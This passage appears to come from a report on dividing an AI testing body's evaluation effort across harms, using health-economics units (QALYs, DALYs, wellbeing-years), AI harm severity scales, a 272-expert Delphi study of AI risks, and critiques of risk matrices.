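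An analyst who knew the costs, the returns and how the body reached its decision could work out an implied exchange rate between the harms. This would help reveal inconsistency, for example if next year's budget implied a rate ten times as high and nobody could explain why. But the body can't use the rate to justify its budget, because the rate only describes what the body decided.

### How reasonable choices can add up to a loss

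If staff may choose either of two incomparable programmes, they may also change their minds, and a series of such changes can leave them worse off by their own standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this problem with a person who keeps switching between law and music. It could easily happen in a testing body:

1. In January, the body starts the improved discrimination programme, with the extra hiring tool.
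2. In April, a new director moves the team to the cyber programme. Neither programme is better, so the move is permissible.
3. In July, the team moves back to discrimination, but the owner of the extra hiring tool has withdrawn access. Only the original discrimination programme is available. It is not worse than the cyber programme, so this move is permissible too.

The body has now exchanged the improved discrimination programme for the original one, which everyone agrees is worse, although no choice looked like a mistake at the time. If the owner then offers access again in return for two evaluator-weeks of help, the staff might sensibly accept. They would be back where they were in January with two fewer evaluator-weeks, and would also have lost time in each handover.

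One response is that constant switching defeats the purpose of both options. A career takes years of commitment to succeed, and a half-finished test programme may produce no results. Broome argues that someone who chooses law over a good musical career has also chosen it over any lesser musical career. By that reasoning, the body's choice in April also settled the July question, and it should stay with the cyber programme unless it is willing to disown that choice. Chang thinks that when the existing reasons don't settle a choice, a person can create a new reason to stay with one option by committing to it.

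An institution would have to write such a commitment down, because the director who made the April decision may have left by July. The staff could keep a list of the programmes they have turned down and refuse any later programme that is worse than one on the list. They would make an exception only if they said openly that circumstances had changed or that the earlier decision was wrong. The British government announced the change when it dropped bias from its AI institute's remit in 2025, which made the decision easier to challenge than a gradual drift that nobody decided on.

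### Dividing a budget without a ranking

A ranking of harms would not be enough to decide how to divide a budget. If everyone agreed that cyber misuse was worse than discrimination, the staff would still have to decide whether cyber misuse should get 30 or 90 of the 100 evaluator-weeks. Chang gives the example of an emergency-room doctor who could save lives for 20 hours a day but works 16 and spends some of the remaining time on good meals. A reasonable way of living includes both saving lives and eating well, so the doctor hasn't misjudged the value of a life.

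The staff can also improve a budget without ranking the harms. Suppose a draft gives 3 weeks to a misinformation trial that needs at least 8 weeks to produce any result. If the staff move those 3 weeks to cyber misuse, they learn more about cyber misuse and no less about misinformation. The revised budget is better whichever harm is worse, and even if the two cannot be compared. Staff can make similar improvements within a single harm area, where they often have a common unit.

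Mather's *Law-making and Incommensurability* similarly argues that incommensurability leaves lawmakers many rational choices and counts mainly against dogmatism. A testing body can therefore reject wasteful splits with some confidence, but it should be modest about the one it picks. Many splits will remain after the wasteful ones are rejected. To narrow them down further, the staff need either a unit that covers more of the harms than any test score does or a way to choose without such a unit.

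## Using one health unit for every harm: the QALY and DALY debates

Health economists have had a common unit for different health outcomes since the 1970s. Anyone dividing a budget between hip replacements and kidney dialysis faces a version of the testing body's problem, because walking without pain and staying alive are different gains. The quality-adjusted life year (QALY) and the disability-adjusted life year (DALY) express both in years. In principle, an analyst could count AI harms the same way, at least where they kill people or make them ill.

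### Years multiplied by a health score

One QALY is a year of life in full health. The analyst gives each state of health a score, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead, and multiplies it by the time a person spends in that state:

QALYs = (years in state A × score for A) + (years in state B × score for B) + …

Someone who lives for 4 years at a quality weight of 0.9 and then 10 years at 0.5 has 3.6 + 5 = 8.6 QALYs. A treatment that kept that person at 0.9 for all 14 years would raise the total to 12.6, a gain of 4 QALYs. QALYs can also describe whole populations. Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, cite a study of England in which women could expect to live 83.3 years and men 79.7, but both could expect about 68.2 QALYs.

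DALYs count losses instead of gains. The World Bank introduced them in 1993 to measure how much healthy life the world loses to each disease, and one DALY is one healthy year lost:

DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability

Years of life lost are the number of deaths multiplied by the years that people of that age could still expect to live. For a short illness, years lived with disability are the number of cases multiplied by the illness's length in years and by a disability weight. The weight runs from 0 for perfect health to 1 for a state as bad as death, the reverse of a QALY score. For example, an outbreak might kill 3 people who each had 30 years left and make 2,000 others ill for a fifth of a year at a weight of 0.05. The deaths account for 3 × 30 = 90 DALYs and the illness for 2,000 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 20, for a total of 110.

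Multiplying years by a score makes sense only if people's preferences meet two conditions. The score they give a health state must not depend on how long it lasts, and they must be indifferent between one extra year for certain and an even chance of two extra years or none. Turner and colleagues report that studies of such gambles consistently find that people are not indifferent. This is a problem for any use of the unit, and a larger one when the unit is applied to tiny chances of vast harm.

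### Asking people how bad an illness is

The scores come from surveys, and researchers have used several kinds of question. The answers in this table are invented.

| Method | What people decide | Example answer | Health score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time trade-off | How many years in full health are as good as 10 years with the condition | 7 years | 0.70 |
| Standard gamble | What chance of a full cure would justify a treatment that otherwise kills at once | 85% | 0.85 |
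| Person trade-off | How many people with the condition must gain a year of life to match 1,000 healthy people gaining one | 1,250 people | 1,000 ÷ 1,250 = 0.80 |
| Paired comparison | Which of two described people is healthier | The first | None until a statistical model combines many answers |

The time trade-off and the standard gamble should give the same value for a health condition, but their results have differed for decades. One explanation is that many people dislike gambling with their lives, so they demand a high chance of a cure before they accept a treatment that could kill them. This makes life with the condition look better than it does in the time trade-off.

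Scores also depend on whom researchers ask. In many studies, patients describe their own health on a short form, such as the EQ-5D, and analysts then convert the answers into scores using values from the general public. Turner and colleagues mention the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's observation that people with paraplegia often adapt to it, which outsiders may not expect. A public survey can therefore give paraplegia a lower score than people who live with it would.

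The Global Burden of Disease study, which produces the best-known DALY estimates, now uses paired comparisons to set its disability weights. *Estimating distributions of health state severity for the global burden of disease* (Burstein, Fleming and colleagues, 2015) reports that the 2013 weights combined the answers of 60,890 people. Respondents read a short description of each condition, so a few words could make a large difference to its weight. *Headache disorders and the Global Burden of Disease study* questions whether those descriptions were adequate. Migraine, which the survey described as causing "great difficulty in daily activities", has a weight of 0.441. Tension-type headache, described as causing "difficulty", has a weight of 0.037, about a twelfth of that. The descriptions also differed in other ways, but it is hard to believe that respondents could judge the ratio so precisely.

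National surveys give some idea of the error that remains in disability weights. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* reports a survey of 37,318 people that produced weights highly correlated with the global ones, although 55 of the 226 comparable weights differed by more than a factor of two. Weights like these can distinguish a mild illness from a grave one, but they are a poor basis for choosing between two programmes with similar totals.

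### Whether some people's years count for less

Harris (1987), in *QALYfying the value of life*, accepts that a patient who prefers one healthy year to three years of severe discomfort has a good reason to choose the treatment with more QALYs, but he denies that this is a reason for a hospital to treat one patient rather than another. In his example, seven people will die without an operation. Six would gain one year each. The seventh, George, would gain seven years, but his operation costs five times as much as each of the others. Treating the six would cost slightly more than treating George and would gain one year fewer in total. A hospital that maximises QALYs would therefore treat George and let the other six die. Harris thinks the hospital should save as many lives as it can, because each life counts for one.

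Harris's "double jeopardy" objection concerns disability. Suppose two people need the same life-saving treatment and would each live another ten years, one in full health and the other with paraplegia at a score of 0.6. Treating the first would yield 10 QALYs and treating the second would yield 6, so a hospital maximizing QALYs would choose the first. The second person has already suffered one misfortune, and the hospital would use it as a reason to let that person die. Harris makes a similar complaint about age, since a younger patient usually has more years to gain. He adds that if a condition mostly affects one race or sex and is expensive to treat, a rule about cost per QALY could disadvantage that whole group.

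*Are QALYs Discriminatory?* (2009), a post on a philosophy blog, replies that Harris's own rule is strange because it counts lives and ignores what each person stands to gain. The rule would put a month for two 90-year-olds ahead of decades for a teenager. Harris does allow that a few hours or days may not be worth having, but he leaves that judgement to the patient. Culyer (2007), defending the British health service's use of QALYs, answers that someone has to compare patients with or without QALYs.

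The philosophers John McKie, Helga Kuhse and Peter Singer and the economist Jeff Richardson defended QALYs in *Double jeopardy, the equal value of lives and the veil of ignorance*. They used John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing who they will turn out to be. They argued that someone who might turn out to be any of the patients would choose the rule that gives the most expected health. This is a serious reply to objections about age, because everyone who lives long enough is young and then old. It is weaker on disability, because the person choosing needs to know how good life with paraplegia is, and the public's score for it may be wrong.

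*The QALY is ableist* (Schneider, 2021) shows how badly public ratings of health states can err. Surveys of the public rate some states as worse than being dead, so those states get negative scores, and extending the life of someone in such a state counts as a loss. Yet people in these states usually consider their lives well worth living.

One repair is to count every extra year of a disabled person's life as a full year, provided that the person prefers it to being dead. *Incorporating societal concerns for fairness in numerical valuations of health programmes* (Nord, Pinto and colleagues, 1999) recommends this. It removes the double jeopardy, but if a year with paraplegia scores 1, preventing paraplegia counts as no gain. An analyst can avoid that result only by using one score for saving lives and another for improving them, and then the total is no longer in a single unit.

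### How the DALY weights changed

The same difficulty had appeared in the DALY weights of the 1990s. According to *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health*, a panel of health professionals used the person trade-off for only 22 conditions, then set the other weights by analogy with those. The panel answered two versions of the question. With blindness, for example:

1. How many blind people would have to gain a year of life to match 1,000 healthy people gaining one?
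2. How many blind people would have to gain a year of sight to match 1,000 healthy people gaining a year of life?

Someone who thinks blind people's lives matter as much as anyone's would answer 1,000 to the first question, which gives blindness a weight of 1 − 1,000 ÷ 1,000 = 0. The same person might answer 5,000 to the second, which gives a weight of 1,000 ÷ 5,000 = 0.2. The procedure required the two weights to match, so to keep the weight of 0.2, the respondent had to change the first answer to 1,250 and accept that a year of life for a blind person was worth four-fifths as much.

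In *The value of DALY life* (1999), Arnesen and Nord argued that this requirement forced people to give answers that went against their ethical beliefs. In a reply, Marie-Louise Essink-Bot and four Dutch colleagues agreed that the two questions need not have the same answer. But they denied that the weights made disabled people's lives worth less, and said that without weights nobody could count any benefit from preventing or curing a disability. Both sides seem right, because an analyst can use a weight for the severity of blindness to count the benefit of preventing it without causing offense, but using that weight to decide whose life to save is offensive.

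The Global Burden of Disease study dropped the person trade-off for its 2010 edition and began asking members of the public which of two people was healthier. Researchers now intend the weights to describe only losses of health, not quality of life, stigma or the worth of the person. This made the weights easier to defend but narrowed what they cover. Turner and colleagues note complaints that the new approach can give blindness too little weight, because a blind person may be in good health and still find many things harder.

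The 2010 edition also dropped two adjustments. Earlier estimates gave less weight to healthy years lost in childhood and old age than to those lost in between. They also discounted future years, usually by 3% a year, so that 30 years of life lost to a death counted as about 20. Both adjustments are value judgements, and removing them changed the ranking of diseases even though the same people were ill.

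Most studies of whether a treatment is worth its cost still discount future health. One argument for doing so is that if analysts discount costs but not health, a programme can look better every time someone postpones it, because its discounted cost falls while its benefit stays the same. The World Health Organization currently advises showing results both with health discounted at 3% and without any discount.

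### What the British health service pays for a QALY

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises England's health service on which medicines to buy. In April, NICE (2026) raised its standard limit from £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY gained to £25,000 to £35,000. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* reports that this was the first formal increase since 1999. A medicine that costs £60,000 more than the existing treatment and gains two more QALYs costs £30,000 per QALY, which is now in the middle of the range.

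The government decided on the increase. NICE said that the new limits aim to support the life sciences industry and the wider economy, and that it expected to recommend three to five more medicines or uses of medicines each year as a result. A trade negotiation is a poor guide to the monetary value of a year of health. The limit is better understood as a spending rule, and anyone who uses it to put a monetary value on harms from AI should describe it that way.

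NICE doesn't treat all QALYs alike, either. Since 2022 it has given extra weight to gains for people with severe illnesses, and Wailoo (2024), in *Technical Support Document 23*, explains how to calculate the weight. The analyst estimates how many QALYs patients would have in the rest of their lives under current care, and compares that with what people of the same age and sex can expect. NICE uses whichever of the two measures gives the higher weight:

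| Weight on each QALY gained | QALYs lost as a share of those expected | Number of QALYs lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | less than 85% | less than 12 |
| 1.2 | 85% to 95% | 12 to 18 |
| 1.7 | at least 95% | at least 18 |

In Wailoo's simplified example, a condition begins at age 20, halves quality of life and causes death at 70 instead of 80. Patients have 25 QALYs left (50 × 0.5) instead of 60, so they lose 35, or 58%. A loss of 35 QALYs would receive the highest weight. But NICE's rules require a discount of 3.5% a year, which reduces the loss to about 13 QALYs and the weight to 1.2. A seemingly technical choice about discounting therefore changes how severe the illness is judged to be.

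The severity weights replaced an earlier bonus for treatments near the end of life. NICE says that the British public values health gains more highly when they go to severely ill people, but that it needs further research on how much more. It set the weights so that they would displace no more treatment elsewhere than the old bonus had. For very rare diseases, NICE uses a separate limit of £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY. So even after decades of using a single unit, NICE still values some QALYs more than others when simply adding them up seems unfair.

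### Oregon's ranking of treatments

Oregon tried using such a unit with fewer exceptions. In 1987 it stopped paying for most organ transplants under Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Coby Howard, a seven-year-old boy with leukaemia, died while his family was trying to raise money for a bone marrow transplant. John Kitzhaber, an emergency doctor and president of the state senate, proposed covering everyone below the poverty line and limiting the treatments covered instead of the number of people. A new Health Services Commission would rank treatments, and the legislature would pay for as many as it could afford, starting from the top. The American Prospect's *Unhealthy Rations* (1991) describes a commission "dominated by health professionals" that had to rank more than 2,000 types of treatment.

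The commission telephoned about 1,000 residents and asked them to rate symptoms and limitations. It combined their ratings with doctors' estimates of what each treatment would achieve, and calculated

priority score = cost of treatment ÷ (gain in health score × years the gain lasts).

A low score meant a high priority. In the first list, from May 1990, capping a tooth cost about $38 and improved health by 0.08 for 4 years. Surgery for an ectopic pregnancy, which can kill the woman if untreated, cost $4,015 and improved health by 0.71 for 48 years. Both cost a little under $120 per QALY, and tooth capping ranked one place above the surgery. Under the formula, capping about 106 teeth was as good as performing one operation for the same price.

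Few people could accept that, and the commission withdrew the list. David Hadorn, an American physician and health policy researcher, argued in 1991 that the problem lay in the method as well as the data. People feel a duty to save an endangered life whenever they can, which the bioethicist Albert Jonsen had called the "rule of rescue". A method that considers only cost and total benefit will keep conflicting with that duty.

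The data were poor. If residents' ratings had implied a gain of 0.02 from capping a tooth instead of 0.08, the procedure would have cost $475 per QALY and ranked far lower on the list. Better data would have removed many such oddities. But as long as analysts add up gains across people, some number of capped teeth will equal one life, so Hadorn's objection still applies even if every estimate is correct.

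For the second list, the commissioners sorted treatments into 17 categories and ranked the categories by judgement. They put treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery first, and those that bring little or no improvement last. Within each category, they ordered treatments mainly by expected benefit and gave cost much less weight. They then moved individual treatments by hand when their positions seemed wrong. The February 1991 list had 709 lines, and the legislature agreed to fund the first 587.

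Residents' ratings still affected the order, and in August 1992 the federal government rejected the plan. It said the ratings partly reflected stereotypes about disabled people's lives and could lead to illegal discrimination. Oregon removed the ratings and won approval in 1993.

Federal law has since limited QALYs more directly. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, from using a cost-per-QALY limit to decide what it covers or pays. It also bars a federally funded research institute from using such a limit to recommend treatments. Under the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, officials negotiating Medicare drug prices may not use evidence that treats extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as less valuable. A 2024 health department rule bars organisations that receive the department's money from denying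 or limiting care because of disability by using a measure that gives less value to extending disabled people's lives. These laws concern health care and still allow researchers to calculate QALYs, so they would probably not stop an American testing body from counting harms in DALYs.

### A hospital attack and ten thousand loan refusals

Suppose a testing body wants to compare two harms. In one, criminals use an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, and 20 patients die who would otherwise have lived another 10 years each. In the other, a bank's AI system wrongly refuses loans to 10,000 people because of their ethnicity.

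The attack causes 20 × 10 = 200 DALYs. The refusals cause none, because they kill nobody and being refused a loan is not an illness. The staff may feel this must be wrong and look for an effect on health, such as anxiety, which is an obvious candidate. The Global Burden of Disease study gives mild anxiety a weight of 0.03. If every refused applicant has it for half a year, the refusals cause 10,000 × 0.5 × 0.03 = 150 DALYs, three-quarters as many as the attack.

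The total is very sensitive to this addition:

| What happens to the 10,000 applicants | DALYs |
|---|---|
| Nobody becomes ill | 0 |
| One in ten has half a year of mild anxiety | 15 |
| All have half a year of mild anxiety | 150 |
| All have half a year of moderate anxiety, at a weight of 0.13 | 650 |

A survey of refused applicants could narrow the range, but it would not fix the larger problem that the staff have measured distress and not discrimination. If the bank also refused 10,000 people who really could not repay a loan, and they became just as anxious, their refusals would also account for 150 DALYs, although the bank had done nothing wrong. If the applicants in the original case never learned why the bank refused them, and borrowed elsewhere at a higher price, their DALY figure would fall back to 0, although the bank had treated them exactly as before and they had less chance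 of challenging the decision.

A DALY total also ignores who bears the loss. The total would not change if the same 10,000 errors fell on applicants at random, but the errors are discriminatory because they fall on one group. The staff could add a weight for unfair treatment. That might well be sensible, but the weight would be their own judgement of how bad discrimination is, and no health survey would support it.

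The same gap affects the other harm areas. DALYs can measure the harm from false claims that persuade people to refuse a vaccine, but not the harm from false claims about where to vote. The theft of a hospital's records counts only if it makes someone ill. A testing body that divided its effort by DALYs alone would move towards medical misinformation and attacks on hospitals, largely because DALYs can measure those harms. DALYs are much more useful for choosing between tests where health is the main thing at stake, such as a test of whether a model can disable hospital equipment and a test of whether it gives dangerous medical advice.

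### Wellbeing-years and money

A wellbeing-year, often called a WELLBY, covers more than health. It is one point of life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. A refused loan can lower life satisfaction without making anyone ill, so the staff could count the harm without describing it as anxiety. If each wrongful refusal lowers satisfaction by 0.3 points for half a year, the total loss is 10,000 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 1,500 wellbeing-years.

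The 20 deaths are harder to convert, because the analyst must decide which point on the scale is as bad as being dead, and the survey answers cannot determine it. Suppose the patients would have rated their lives at 8. If the point is 0, the loss from the attack is 200 × 8 = 1,600 wellbeing-years, which is worse than the refusals. If the point is 1, the loss is 200 × 7 = 1,400, and the refusals are worse.

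Adaptation is a problem here too. People who have faced discrimination all their lives may expect it and report a smaller drop in satisfaction than people facing it for the first time. Their loss would then count for less, much as Harris's patient had less claim to treatment because of an earlier misfortune. Wellbeing-years are still an improvement for harms such as loneliness or lost income, where most of what matters is how people's lives go for them.

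Money covers the widest range of harms, and governments already use it to compare roads, hospitals and flood defences. The UK Treasury's 2021 guidance valued a wellbeing-year at £13,000 in 2019 prices. *The hidden costs of Dutch dietary choices* values each DALY at 50,000 to 100,000 euros, based on what Dutch society appears willing to pay for a QALY. At those prices the attack costs 10 to 20 million euros and the anxiety from the refusals costs 7.5 to 15 million, the same ratio as in DALYs.

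The ratio changes if the price of a QALY depends on how people gain or lose the years. *The social value of a QALY* models British willingness to pay and estimates a QALY's value at about £70,000 for saving a life in danger, £35,000 for extending a life and £10,000 for improving its quality. If the staff treat DALYs as QALYs lost, the attack costs 200 × £70,000 = £14 million and the anxiety costs 150 × £10,000 = £1.5 million. The attack is now more than nine times as bad as the anxiety, rather than a third worse. There is a reasonable case for the higher price for saving lives, which resembles the rule of rescue, but the staff would have to adopt it knowingly.

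If the staff measure harms in money, they can also include losses unrelated to health. If 10,000 refused applicants each pay £500 more to borrow elsewhere, that adds £5 million. The staff can add a ransom payment or a hospital's repair bill to the same total.

Discrimination itself remains the hardest part to price. The staff could ask members of the affected group what they would pay to avoid it, but poorer people can pay less, and asking this implies that the group should have to buy equal treatment. They could ask the general public instead, but the answers would depend partly on how much the public sympathises with the group. Analysts often use one average price for everyone so that a poor person's life doesn't count for less than a rich person's. That is a decision about fairness, and the staff must make it before they can use the prices. They might do better to describe each harm in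 its own terms and then judge which amounts of different harms are equally bad, as people do when they build severity scales that mix deaths, money and civic harm.

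## Severity scales that equate deaths, money and civic damage

A severity scale is a table with a row for each level of harm, such as minor or severe, and a column for each kind of harm. Each cell contains an anchor, an example of how bad that kind of harm must be to reach that level. Users treat the anchors in a row as equally bad, so they can compare a cyber-attack with discrimination without converting either into years of health or euros.

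*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses a severity scale that equates deaths, money and civic damage, which it adapted from two earlier works. The first is a framework for describing harm from AI that Hoffmann and Frase published in 2023 at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), an American policy research centre. The second is a set of severity scales that the researcher Simon Mylius published in 2024. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI did harm, classifies its cases using a version of the CSET framework.

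The adapted scale has five levels and ten kinds of harm. Five of the ten columns, in shortened form, are:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Differential treatment | Democratic norms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Noticeable bias at most | Slight irregularities at most | Small leak of basic data at most |
| 2 Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear or systemic discrimination | Election interference | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
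| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread or institutionalised discrimination | Systematic voter suppression | Up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Oppression, up to apartheid-like conditions | Authoritarian takeover | Over 1 million people, up to mass surveillance |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion | Oppression on a global scale | Global collapse of democracy | Global loss of privacy |

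The other columns cover infrastructure, property, the environment, toxic content, and human and civil rights.

The hospital attack that kills 20 patients belongs at level 3. The 10,000 loan refusals count as discrimination on this scale, even if they make nobody ill. Their level is less clear, because "systemic" discrimination is at level 2 and "institutionalised" discrimination is at level 3, and a bank's biased software could be called either. The applicants' £5 million in extra borrowing costs would also be at level 3. The staff could reasonably conclude that the two harms are about equally severe. However, an attack would also be at level 3 whether it killed one patient or 99.

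Treating anchors as equal also sets exchange rates, even if nobody meant to. At the bottom of level 3, one death matches a loss of $1 million. At the bottom of level 4, 100 deaths match $100 million, which is the same rate. But at the bottom of level 5, a million deaths match $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. It is hard to see why a death should be equated with a tenth as much money in a larger disaster.

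An earlier draft of the scale implied an even lower rate of $10,000 per death, because catastrophic losses started at $10 billion. The researchers tested that draft on six experts, who talked through their reasoning as they used it. The experts thought the threshold was too low, and some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion but left level 4 ending at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion doesn't fall into any level.

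### A panel of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues used the scale in a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and then answer again. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries through invitations, referrals and an open form. Each expert needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. The panel included staff from the British and South Korean AI safety institutes, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

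The study covered 24 risks over the next five years. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among the five severity levels. They did this for two scenarios:

- business as usual, in which organisations and governments keep up their current practices but add no further protections against AI risks
- pragmatic mitigations, in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

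The researchers calculated a mean severity from the answers:

mean severity = 1 × *p*<sub>1</sub> + 2 × *p*<sub>2</sub> + 3 × *p*<sub>3</sub> + 4 × *p*<sub>4</sub> + 5 × *p*<sub>5</sub>

where *p*<sub>1</sub> is the probability of negligible harm, *p*<sub>2</sub> of minor harm, and so on. For example, one expert gave discrimination a 70% chance of substantial harm and a 30% chance of severe harm, which is a mean of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.3, with no chance of catastrophe.

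These are the panel's results for the risks closest to the four harm areas:

| Harm area | Closest risk in the study | Experts in that risk | Mean severity, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 100 | 3.44 or less | At least 5% | At least 5% |
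| Misinformation | False or misleading information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 7% |
| Cyber misuse | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Loss of control | AI pursuing its own goals (misalignment) | 125 | 3.44 or less | About 17% | 9% |
| Loss of control | AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |

The means for discrimination and misalignment are upper limits because neither was among the five most severe risks, the lowest of which scored 3.44. The 5% for discrimination is the minimum the panel gave any of the 24 risks, even with mitigations. The 7% for false information comes from PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, a trade-press account of the study.

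Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, five were still above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation.

The categories don't match a testing body's harm areas closely. The cyber figure also covers biological weapons and autonomous weapons, so nobody can tell how much of the 21% concerns hacking. The dangerous capabilities category includes deception and self-replication, which are central to loss of control, but also cyber skills that criminals could use. Face-matching software that makes more mistakes with Black women probably belongs under unequal performance across groups, which is a separate risk. A deliberate campaign of false claims belongs under disinformation, since the study's "false information" covers only what AI systems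 produce or spread inadvertently.

### Equal means with different chances of catastrophe

The five risks with the highest mean severity scored between 3.44 and 3.49, but their chances of catastrophe ranged from 12.8% to 21.5%. A testing body that divided 100 evaluator-weeks between misinformation and cyber misuse in proportion to mean severity would give each about 50. If it divided them in proportion to the chance of catastrophe, misinformation would get 38 and cyber misuse 62.

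An invented pair of risks shows how much a mean can hide:

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of minor harm | 0% | 25% |
| Chance of substantial harm | 50% | 25% |
| Chance of severe harm | 50% | 25% |
| Chance of catastrophic harm | 0% | 25% |
| Mean severity | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Expected loss, using the lowest amount in each level | $50.5 million | $25 billion |

The means are equal because the formula treats every step up the scale as the same size. In money, the minimum loss for each level rises 100-fold from substantial to severe and 1,000-fold from severe to catastrophic. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), which analyses 1,498 recorded AI incidents labelled from 1 to 5 for severity, also warns that such labels give an order but do not justify treating the steps as equal.

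Some researchers use only the order. *AI Harmonics* (2025), for example, proposes a risk measure that ranks groups of people by how severely AI harms them, without assuming anything about the distances between ranks. This avoids a doubtful calculation, but staff cannot tell from order alone which of the invented risks is worse. Risk A is more likely to cause at least substantial harm, but only Risk B can cause a catastrophe, so staff have to judge how much worse a catastrophe is.

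### What the panel's figures can support

Saeri and colleagues say that the outcomes used to define a severity level may not be equally severe. They give the example of permanent authoritarian rule, which is on the same level as more than 1 million deaths but might be closer in severity to more than 100 million. This matters most for misinformation and concentrated power, whose worst outcomes are political.

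The scale is also inconsistent about misinformation. Its column for democratic norms gives widespread misinformation campaigns as an example of minor harm, while its column for toxic content gives nationwide disinformation as an example of severe harm. Experts gave each risk a single rating covering all ten columns, and the researchers acknowledge that some experts may have concentrated on one kind of harm. Two experts who expected the same campaign could therefore have rated it two levels apart.

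Experts could also convert discrimination back into money. One argued that biased decisions in recruitment, insurance and loans would cost more than $2 billion a year, and that it would be hard to keep the cost of discrimination under $20 billion a year even with mitigations. A $20 billion loss falls in the gap between severe and catastrophic, but over the study's five years, annual losses of that size would total $100 billion, the threshold for catastrophic. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* describes a similar difficulty in counting incidents, because nobody has settled whether repeated failures of one system are one incident or many. If staff rate 10,000 loan refusals separately, each is a negligible harm, and the scale has no rule for adding them up.

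Experts gave severity ratings only for risks they said they knew about, so the group of raters differed by risk, from 34 people for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. This helps because a specialist in hiring software may know little about malware, but people who work on a risk may also be unusually worried about it. A testing body that compares 12.8% for false information with 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks is therefore partly comparing different groups of raters.

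Each expert chose up to three risks that concerned them most from all 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%. Overreliance and unsafe use of AI came eighth, but ranked twentieth by mean severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks may be more salient to people outside the field, or that the scale misses part of what worries experts. The second explanation is plausible for overreliance, because one expert described it as a gradual loss of human judgement that is very hard to reverse, and none of the ten columns measures that.

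The percentages are averages of expert opinion, not observed frequencies. The intervals show roughly how much each average might change with a different sample of similar experts. The true probability could lie outside them, since the whole panel could be too worried or too relaxed. Earlier forecasting research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Forecasting tournaments have produced probabilities of only 0.01% to 0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030, although they defined catastrophe far more strictly, with one using a threshold of 800 million deaths.

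The study is therefore reasonable evidence that many specialists take catastrophic cyber or weapons misuse seriously and expect ordinary precautions to reduce the risk without removing it. It is only weak evidence that cyber misuse is worse than misinformation, because the intervals overlap and the anchors may be biased towards harms that are easy to count. The study gives no basis for ranking risks whose means differ by 0.05.

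### How a risk matrix can put two risks in the wrong order

Many organisations combine a severity scale with a likelihood scale in a risk matrix, a grid whose cells each have a priority such as low, medium or high. The risk analyst Tony Cox has long argued that these grids can mislead their users. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example from Cox and colleagues that applies an American military standard to two fuel leaks. The first spills an ounce five times an hour, and the second spills ten pounds once a week. Both count as frequent, but the first gets a medium priority because its severity is negligible, while the second gets a high priority. Yet the first leak loses 1 × 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the second.

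The same thing can happen with the money column of the AI scale. Suppose a testing body compares two cyber-attacks and uses one likelihood band for everything between 10% and 50%:

| | Attack X | Attack Y |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if it happens | $90 million | $110 million |
| Severity level | 3 | 4 |
| Probability | 45% | 11% |
| Likelihood band | 10% to 50% | 10% to 50% |
| Priority in the matrix | Lower | Higher |
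| Probability × loss | $40.5 million | $12.1 million |

Attack Y gets the higher priority because its loss is just over a boundary, although the expected loss from Attack X is more than three times as large. Likelihoods of 45% and 11% count as equal because they fall in the same band.

Cox also found that a matrix can do worse than random ranking, which Krisper says can happen when one factor tends to fall as the other rises. Attacks X and Y are a mild example, since the more damaging attack is also the less likely one. Many AI harms probably follow this pattern, with frequent small errors and rare disasters, so a testing body has to take the problem seriously.

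Krisper also objects to arithmetic on labels. If staff score a risk 3 for likelihood and 2 for severity, multiplying the scores gives 6, which has no clear meaning because the scores only put risks in order. Nobody would multiply the words "high" and "moderate", and replacing them with numbers adds no information.

Saeri and colleagues avoided some of these errors by asking for a percentage at each severity level instead of a likelihood band. The project's website is more open to Cox's criticism. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Delphi findings* charts each risk's expected severity against its likelihood of significant harm, and describes risks towards the upper right as both more severe and more likely. But expected severity already includes likelihood, so a risk can move up and to the right just because experts think serious harm is more probable, even if the harm would be no worse.

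### Correcting a published scale

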